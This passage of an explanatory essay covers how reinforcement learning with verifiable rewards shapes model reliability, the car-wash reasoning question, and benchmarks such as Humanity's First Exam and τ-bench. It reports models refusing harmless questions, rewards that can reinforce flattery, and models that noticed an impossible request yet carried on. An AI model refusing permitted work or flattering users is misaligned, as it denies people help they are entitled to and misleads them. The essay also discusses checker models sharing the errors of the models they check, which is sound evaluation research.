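Suppose an algebra problem has the answer 12. The training software gives the problem to the model several times, and the attempts differ. A checking program compares each final answer with 12 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it would run the code on a set of tests instead.

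A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem every attempt would earn it. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore compares each attempt with the others in its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's "advantage". If two of four attempts are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

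| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The optimizer then changes the weights so that attempts 1 and 4 become more probable and attempts 2 and 3 less probable. The adjustment covers the whole answer, so if attempt 1 included a mistake that the model later corrected, the mistake becomes more probable along with the correction. Over many problems, though, habits that often lead to right answers should become more probable overall.

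If only one of the four attempts is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four fail, the average and the standard deviation are both 0, and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantages are also all 0 when all four attempts succeed, but in that case the model had little left to learn from the problem.

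How often a group contains both successes and failures depends on the model's chance of solving the problem and on the number of attempts. For independent attempts, the probabilities are:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Mixed results in 4 attempts | Mixed results in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

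RLVR mainly strengthens a model on tasks that a program can check and that the model already solves some of the time. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless for training, even when attempts are sampled in groups of sixteen. Cai and colleagues call such problems a "dead zone" and point out that they are the ones a developer would most like the model to learn from.

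### What a checker makes possible

Karpathy turns this into a general rule about automation. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argues that being able to verify a task's result matters more for training than being able to specify how to do the task. His three requirements are that the model can start the task afresh, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. Code with a good set of tests meets all three. Advising a company on strategy meets none, because the company can't go back to last year and try something else, and its managers may never agree on whether the advice was good.

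Mathematics can be checked unusually strictly in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could carefully read. Lean's community certified it the day after its release. By Alpöge's account, he guided the approach until Claude moved well ahead of him near the end, so the proof is a joint achievement of a mathematician and a model. It is still the clearest example of a peak in a checkable field.

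We can't tell from the proof whether RLVR produced this peak, because it doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model. A checker also helps after training. If Lean rejects a thousand failed attempts and accepts one, the failures waste only computing time, so a mathematician can benefit from the model's pass@k and not just its pass@1. Someone asking for strategic advice has no such filter and has to judge the attempts themselves. Checkable work would therefore look like a strength of AI even if developers had spread their training evenly over all subjects. Easy checking is also a good reason to choose such work for a product.

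### The car-wash question

The best-known example of the opposite is a question that spread online in early 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

In February 2026, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). The test was for Opper, a company that sells access to the models. On a single attempt, 11 models correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 never were. The wrong answers typically said that walking such a short distance saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" at first, but with the strange argument that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. It repeated this argument in all ten later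 attempts, but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The question is harder for people than its popularity suggests, at least when they have two buttons and no reason to think hard. Many of the 53 models were also old or small. Karpathy gives a related warning, reported by The Decoder, that people who try a free voice assistant and people who pay for the best coding agent are often arguing about different models. A silly answer from one model and a brilliant program from another don't show that either model is jagged.

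But some stronger and newer models failed. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models that was online by June 2026, 22 answered "walk" and 12 gave the correct answer, "drive". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were right, while GPT-5.4 was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 was also wrong, although the older Opus 4.6 was right. Grok 4, which had been right ten times out of ten in February, was now wrong. Two other Grok models were polled in versions with and without reasoning, and only the reasoning versions chose "drive".

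The poll predates the leading models of autumn 2026, so it can't show whether they still fail the question. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models in November answered 96% to 98% of their easy questions correctly on a single try. This makes failure on the poll's question less likely, but it isn't a direct test. A correct answer would also be weaker evidence of reasoning than it was in February, because models may recognize the question. In Opper's poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro described it as a known test of AI reasoning and cited web pages about it.

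New questions of the same kind avoid that problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated but contain plenty of numbers to calculate with, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 meters under water, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A correct response points out the problem and refuses to make the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, although it had failed the original question in Opper's poll. GPT-5.5, which had passed it, scored 45.5%. These results show that a single famous question ranks models poorly. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had defeated a strong model, so the scores are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

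The failures rarely came from missing knowledge. In cases where a model had gone along with an impossible request, Wu and colleagues asked it about the relevant fact separately, and it could often answer correctly. Some models identified the problem but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines what causes the wrong answer by comparing the probabilities that seven models assigned to "walk" and "drive". Six preferred walking in all six phrasings of a question about getting to a car wash 100 meters away, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Removing or changing the distance moved every model toward driving, while changes to the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. As the distance grew, the models shifted from walking to driving along a curve much like the one for a trip to a coffee shop, but moved toward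 driving by a fairly constant amount. The need to bring the car thus counted as one consideration among several, although it should have determined the answer.

The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings, yet it had been right only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test. Small differences in how researchers ask the question evidently matter a great deal. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results by changing the prompt. The model failed all 20 attempts at the plain question. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score to 30%, but instructing it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action raised it to 85%. As with letter counting, much of the improvement came from what the model wrote before its answer.

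The verifiability argument does not easily explain these results, because the car-wash question is very easy to check. A program could score "drive" as 1 and "walk" as 0, and a developer could generate thousands of similar questions. Karpathy has since added that ability also depends on which tasks developers include in training, and that they choose these partly by what will earn money. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a talk from April 2026, quotes the rule: "If you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly." It cites the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as evidence that models improve at whatever developers train them on.

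The revised argument accounts for the car wash example, but it can also explain almost any other weakness afterward. Developers rarely publish their full mix of training tasks, so one can assume that nobody trained for the task in question. Karpathy is not fully satisfied with it either. Next-token prediction may also be part of the explanation, since advice about very short trips usually recommends walking, and a model biased toward familiar text would tend to repeat that advice.

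### New abilities or old ones made dependable

If RLVR works only on problems that a model sometimes solves, it may just bring out the model's existing abilities more often rather than give it new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the same problems to open models before and after RLVR and letting each model make many attempts. The main mathematics experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

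On a single attempt, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. An example with two invented problems shows how both results can be true:

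| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at A, which it already solved half the time, but has removed its small chance of solving B. With one attempt, the gain on A is larger than the loss on B. With 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B at least once.

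A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For 24 of 25 very hard problems the base model had solved in one test, at least one line of reasoning was sound. The base models also did better than the trained models on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of solving problems.

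*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, September 2026) tested for crossovers in nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing multiple models. The crossovers were therefore less certain than the curves alone had made them look, though this doesn't prove that the others were accidents.

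The token limit affected the comparison because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of one base model's attempts and 12.2% of those by its trained version, DeepScaleR. This understated what the base model could do, and the two models' curves did not cross. They crossed visibly at 16,000 tokens, but the crossover was statistically supported only at 32,000.

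Yang then used the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters had genuine crossovers, beginning between about 11 and 63 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss in two models with 7 billion parameters. The smaller models got worse on particular problems rather than on hard problems in general. For example, the base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RLVR, one of the trained models solved the first 105 times but never solved the second.

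On average, training improved the model's results on hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept giving it. Even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model failed to recover on most of these problems. Such errors are particularly hard for a product team to catch, because a model that gives the same answer every time looks dependable, and even a majority vote among several attempts returns the same mistake.

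Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve problems on which their every attempt fails. They first gave a model up to 256 attempts at each problem to find which it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose 20 problems from around that boundary, had a stronger model write solutions, and briefly trained the first model on them. They then applied RLVR on a suitable range of problems. They repeated this cycle three times, remeasuring the boundary each time.

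Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests were AIME exams with only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises an exam score by 3.3 points. The result shows that a training program that includes RLVR can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but not that RLVR alone can do so, since the written solutions added outside knowledge, much as distillation does.

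Nobody outside the leading companies can easily repeat these comparisons on frontier models, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the base models behind their main products. These companies also train for longer, on more kinds of tasks, and with methods they keep private. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training and tasks with many steps might produce new abilities. The Riemann proof shows that a frontier model can help produce new mathematics, but not whether its base model could have found the same steps in enough attempts. There is good evidence from some small models that RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, but this is still a guess for frontier models.

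### From conversation to mathematics

The verifiability argument also assumes that practice helps mainly on tasks close to those practiced. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the training questions independently of how the model earned rewards. The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts per run, using competition mathematics in some runs and ordinary chat requests in others.

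For mathematics, a simple program could check the answer against a known solution. Alternatively, a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, could score the whole response without seeing any solution. The reward model always scored responses to chat requests, since these requests have no single right answer.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
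|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, scored by reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, with program and reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers, which kept a small advantage only on the hardest problems. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet they raised the code score by 24 points. In an error analysis on MATH500, the models made fewer reasoning mistakes, so tidier formatting does not fully explain the improvement.

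Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers improved conversation considerably, but far less than training on chat did. Changing only the reward on mathematics problems made little difference, because one correct response to such a problem can be better than another in only a few ways. The best conversation scores required both open-ended prompts and a reward model.

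A language model judged the conversations, and it might share some of the reward model's biases. Yin and colleagues checked for one such bias with a second conversation test that discounted length and formatting, and the model trained on chat still led by 77.0 to 62.8. Rewards based on approval can also reinforce flattery, because people sometimes approve of it.

One explanation for the surprising gains in mathematics is that the base model already had much of the ability, and several kinds of reinforcement learning could bring it out. This fits the study's other finding that most of the gains on checkable tasks arrived with only 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving with more. It would also agree with Yue and colleagues. The trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, but the base model might still overtake them with more attempts.

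The experiment used small models and short training runs, and frontier developers may see less transfer once they have made the easy gains. Even so, the results make it unsafe to predict how well a model will do a task from how hard the task is to check. Yin and colleagues note that commercial developers often combine both kinds of reward, so a finished model that writes excellent code but gives poor advice may have had plenty of training on advice. Buyers therefore have to try the model on the task itself.

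## Easy questions asked repeatedly in Humanity's First Exam

One correct answer doesn't show a buyer whether a model would get the same task right again or handle a slightly different version. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure both, using questions that typically take a person about a minute. Google announced it on 24 November 2026, along with a competition on testing reliability, in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the very hard academic test that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

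### From silly mistakes to 136 families

Humanity's First Exam covers 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, reading text in a picture and putting a list in order. The researchers drew up the list starting from popular social media posts about models' silly mistakes. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to fail the question at least once in four attempts.

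For each seed question, the researchers wrote four variants that tested the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. In one family, the seed asks for the color of the second letter in every word of a sentence. Three of its variants ask instead for the colors of the third letters on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model on a panel that had by then grown to seven.

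Four people answered each seed independently, with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. Of the 315 families, the researchers removed 64 because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. That was nearly half of the families that people had found easy, which suggests how much checking a product team's own evaluation set (a fixed collection of test cases with a way to grade each answer) may need. After dropping one variant per family, they had 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, 316 of which included an image. They published 112 prompts and kept the rest private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

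Every seed and variant had already caused at least one model to fail, so the prompts are not a fair sample of what people ask, and a 4% error rate here does not imply 4% in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues accept this. They point out that 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after they had finished collecting prompts, and that these models do about as well on seeds as on variants. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the exam only records the weaknesses of the models used to build it.

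### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Each model answered every prompt six times, which was enough to estimate its pass^4 on that prompt. Family pass^4 multiplies the estimates for the four prompts in a family:

family pass^4 = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄

P₁ to P₄ are the four estimates of pass^4, and their product is the chance that all sixteen answers, four on each prompt, are correct.

| Correct answers out of six | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 or fewer |
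|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pass^4 for that prompt | 100% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

If a model answers three of a family's four prompts correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six, it gets 23 of 24 answers right. Its pass@1 is 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 33%. If it gets the fourth prompt right only three times, its pass@1 is still 87.5%, but its family pass^4 is zero.

The table gives averages over all families for eight of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting. The last column shows what family pass^4 would be if every attempt failed independently at the model's average rate.

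| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

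The first five models are the highest-ranked, and their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Much of that increase comes from multiplying single-try success rates. All the models score higher than the last column because their failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

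Kelly and colleagues compare these scores with family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the sixteen attempts at a family succeeds. Most of the models score 100%, and they conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. This conclusion is too generous, because a model can score 100% without ever solving three of a family's four prompts. Extra attempts hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, and a user with one of the prompts it keeps failing would reasonably say that the model can't solve it.

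The largest or latest model was not always the most reliable. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the later GPT-6.1 Sol, at 79.1%, though Astra and Sol are different product lines. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a lower-tier model that scored 67.6%, partly because Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time. All the questions were harmless, and a single refusal is enough to fail a run of sixteen. If refusals and other missing answers counted as correct, Opus would score 67.4% and Sonnet 70.0%. The margins of error are six to eight points either way, so some of these rankings might change if the test were repeated. Within a single product line, newer versions did better, sometimes by a lot. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

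### Pictures and the limits of reasoning

The nine highest-ranked models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Humanity's First Exam used Claude Fable 5.2 to read one failed response for each model and prompt and name the main cause of the error. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, including 31% in which the tested model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling, chose the same cause 84% of the time, and attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual perception.

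The difference in scores between the two kinds of family is better evidence than the 73% figure that models are less reliable with pictures. Since 58% of the prompts contain an image, visual errors would be common anyway. People also only spot-checked the labels.

In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem. Near misses are a problem for products because a user who sees a count of 13 has no reason to suspect that the right number is 14. In another 8% of failed cases, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. This looks like the pull toward familiar text that McCoy and colleagues found in ciphers.

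More reasoning before the answer helped a great deal with text and much less with pictures. The table gives family pass^4 for three models at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort tested for each.

| Type of task | Gemini 4 Carbon: low | Gemini 4 Carbon: high | GPT-6.2 Astra: low | GPT-6.2 Astra: high | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: low | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% | 57.2% | 98.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
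| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 90.1% | 50.4% | 62.4% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Averaged over the 18 models, extra reasoning added 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions about the form of the answer, but only 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen used about 23 times as many reasoning tokens at the higher setting, but did no better overall, and its vision score fell. Written steps probably help only if they start from correct information. A model can go through a word's letters one at a time once it has spelled the word out, but if it misreads a picture, it will reason from the wrong description.

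Turning reasoning off can still make a model much less reliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family pass^4 of 8.0% with no reasoning tokens, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort, so low effort gave it most of the benefit.

### How people did

People and models had trouble with different questions. On the 315 candidate seeds, people were right 84% of the time in the vision category and 76% in mathematics and symbols. On the seeds that made it into the exam, models were right 83% of the time in vision and 98% in mathematics and symbols. Kelly and colleagues also ranked 19 skills by human accuracy and by model accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where 1 means they are identical and −1 means they are exactly reversed. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest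 skills for people and among the hardest for models.

The reversal may not hold for tasks in general because of the kind of selection Narayanan criticizes. The two rankings also come from different sets of questions and cover just 19 skills. A comparison within the final exam is more useful to a product team. There, models got 89% of attempts right on seeds that all four people had solved, and 93% on seeds that only three had solved. Asking colleagues which questions they find tricky would therefore be a poor way to find the ones a model will fail.

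The questions were not trivial for people either. Human accuracy on the 136 seeds in the final exam was 90.8%, and twelve of the models had a higher pass@1 over all 544 prompts. The selection of seeds had favored people, whose accuracy was 80.3% before the researchers removed the seeds that too few people had solved. When one question concerned an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. On another, three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Claims that people do better on easy questions can also go out of date quickly. SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning, has a human score of 83.7% from nine participants. The statement on its website that this beat every model tested is now crossed out.

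People never took the sixteen-answer test. Sixteen independent answers at 90.8% accuracy would all be right only 21% of the time, but this is a bad estimate of human consistency, because someone who has understood a question will usually answer it the same way again. Kelly and colleagues reply that the models were no more reliable on the 86 families whose seeds all four people had solved. Of the 18 models, 13 scored lower on those families than on the other 50. That makes it unlikely that confusing seeds caused the failures, but it doesn't show how a person would have scored on family pass^4. The exam shows that models are inconsistent on these questions, but it is only a plausible guess that people are more consistent.

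### One prompt failed, three prompts passed

If a model failed because it lacked a skill, it should fail every prompt in a family that tests that skill. Humanity's First Exam checks this by comparing scores on single prompts with scores on whole families. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single prompts is 93.8%. Its family pass^4 would also be 93.8% if failures on related prompts always occurred together, and about 77.4% (0.938⁴) if they were independent. The measured figure was 80.5%, much closer to the figure for independent failures. Among the twelve highest-ranked models, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than independent failures would produce.

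Kelly and colleagues also report that in 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, it failed on exactly one prompt and got the other three right every time. Because failures are rare, a high share would be expected even by chance. If a model failed 7% of prompts at random, about 89% of the affected families would have just one failing prompt.

For a team deciding how much to test, the correlation between prompts in the same family is more informative. It was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 would mean that related prompts are no more alike than unrelated ones. If each prompt is scored as simply pass or fail, and a model fails 6% of prompts with a correlation of 0.15, then a failure on one prompt raises the chance of failing any given related prompt to about 20%. That is a good reason to test similar cases after a failure, although most of them will pass. A success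 lowers the chance only to about 5%, so a successful demonstration gives almost no information about the next case of the same kind.

Some of this may come from how different the variants are. The prompts about colored letters use separate pictures, and a model that misreads a neon sign may still read a whiteboard correctly. But real inputs also differ in such ways, so a team that tests an invoice reader on one invoice from each supplier is assuming the reader will handle that supplier's other invoices the same way.

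### Different models, the same mistake

Different models often fail on the same prompt. In 122 of the families, at least two of the 18 models failed, and in 83 of these, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed on the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

A wrong reference answer would produce this pattern, and people had tested only the seeds. But the researchers had checked this family by hand and found the answer unambiguous. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failed cases from all 18 models, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers, about 170, as possibly correct or defensible. One faulty prompt that every model failed every time would account for 108 of those, so faulty prompts can explain only a small part of the overlap, provided that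 Claude did not make the same mistakes as the other models.

The overlap matters because many products use a second model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, which is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. The worst case is 5%, when the first model also accepts every false claim that the checker accepts.

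Choosing a checker from another model family reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and used two methods to read their judgments from their internal activity. Pairs of related models both accepted 9.8% of false claims under the first method and 8.4% under the second. Pairs of unrelated models both accepted 8.9% under each method, so they did slightly worse than related pairs under the second. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they were related.

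Shared errors also appear in much larger collections of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) covers over 350 models and reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying two excellent models may therefore help a team less than it hopes.

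Asking more models helps less than one might expect, partly because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. The weaker models in the vote explain part of this, but on average 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

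Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system that chooses among its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Even when at least one model is right, it is difficult to identify the correct answer. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and always picking a correct answer when one existed would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and they achieved almost none of that improvement.

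A second model still catches some errors. Three models never failed the spatial prompt that the other 15 failed, but a team would not have known in advance which three to use. A check that doesn't depend on reading the same picture, such as comparing a count with a stock record, is less likely to fail when the first model does.

### Google's grader and the missing tools

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, including those from competitors' models. Kim and colleagues' findings give some reason to worry about bias. When they used a model as a judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. But their judge used its own answers as the answer key, while Gemini was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, which leaves much less room for bias. Claude's review found few correct answers marked wrong, but it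 covered only failed cases, so it could not have revealed wrong answers marked right.

Gemini also generated most of the images, but Kelly and colleagues say Google's models gained no obvious advantage, because models from other companies had the highest scores on the image families. The choice of prompts may have mattered more. The failures of seven models determined which variants to keep, and three of those models were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models fail on some of the same questions as their predecessors, the exam is a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's models, which could explain some of OpenAI's lead.

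Kelly and colleagues tested all the models without tools, on single questions with single answers, so that the scores would describe the models alone. A product's error rate could be quite different if it lets the model enlarge part of an image or sort a list with a short program. In a longer task, one early miscount can make everything after it wrong.

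## Customer-service agents run repeatedly on the same task

An agent that handles refunds has to question the customer, look up the order, apply the company's rules and change a record. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, tested models on this kind of work in *τ-bench* (tau stands for "tool-agent-user"). A language model plays the customer, so a team can run the same request as often as it likes.

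### A return that rules out an exchange

The retail part of τ-bench simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's database. A language model plays the customer, using a private instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The airline part has 50 tasks, compared with 115 in retail, but its rules are more complicated. For example, the number of bags a passenger may check depends on the cabin class.

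In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A good agent would go through roughly these steps:

1. Find her account from her name and zip code, and look up the order.
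2. Look up the other versions of the pet bed and the chair, and find the cheapest available ones.
3. Add up what the exchange would save, $41.64, and compare it with the refund for the bottle, $54.04.
4. Explain the rule, tell her both amounts and get her agreement.
5. Return the bottle to her credit card and change nothing else.

A program then compares the final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can otherwise take any course. An agent that overlooks a cheaper chair will give the wrong saving, and one that makes the exchange first can no longer make the return. An agent that gets everything else right but mentions only one amount also fails. But an agent that returns the bottle without asking for the customer's agreement, which the policy requires, still passes. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent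 followed every rule, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, failed 40 of the 115 retail tasks in one run. In a review of those failures, four turned out to be caused by mistakes in the customer's instruction. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made a wrong decision, such as immediately exchanging one item for a customer who wanted to exchange two. In 19%, it left part of the work undone. For example, one customer wanted the address corrected on all orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

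Removing the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score on retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there seem to have come from common sense about how shops work. On airline tasks, removing the policy lowered its score from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent that hardly uses a company's written rules could therefore test well if those rules are ordinary, then fail when the company introduces an unusual one.

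### One conversation per customer

A programmer can let a model write ten programs and keep the one that passes the tests, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a reasonable measure for code. A customer has one conversation with an agent, and a large company has millions of them. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

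If GPT-4o had had an independent 61.2% chance of success on each run of every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time, but it solved many others on only some runs. The researchers had set the agent's randomness to the minimum and the customer's to a normal level, so much of the variation probably came from customers phrasing the same request differently.

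A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks had dates in the past. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of the test, reports that invalid tasks remain and that the usual way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. The test also relies on simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In one of the 2024 failures, the simulated customer accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features, though real customers do that too.

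### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

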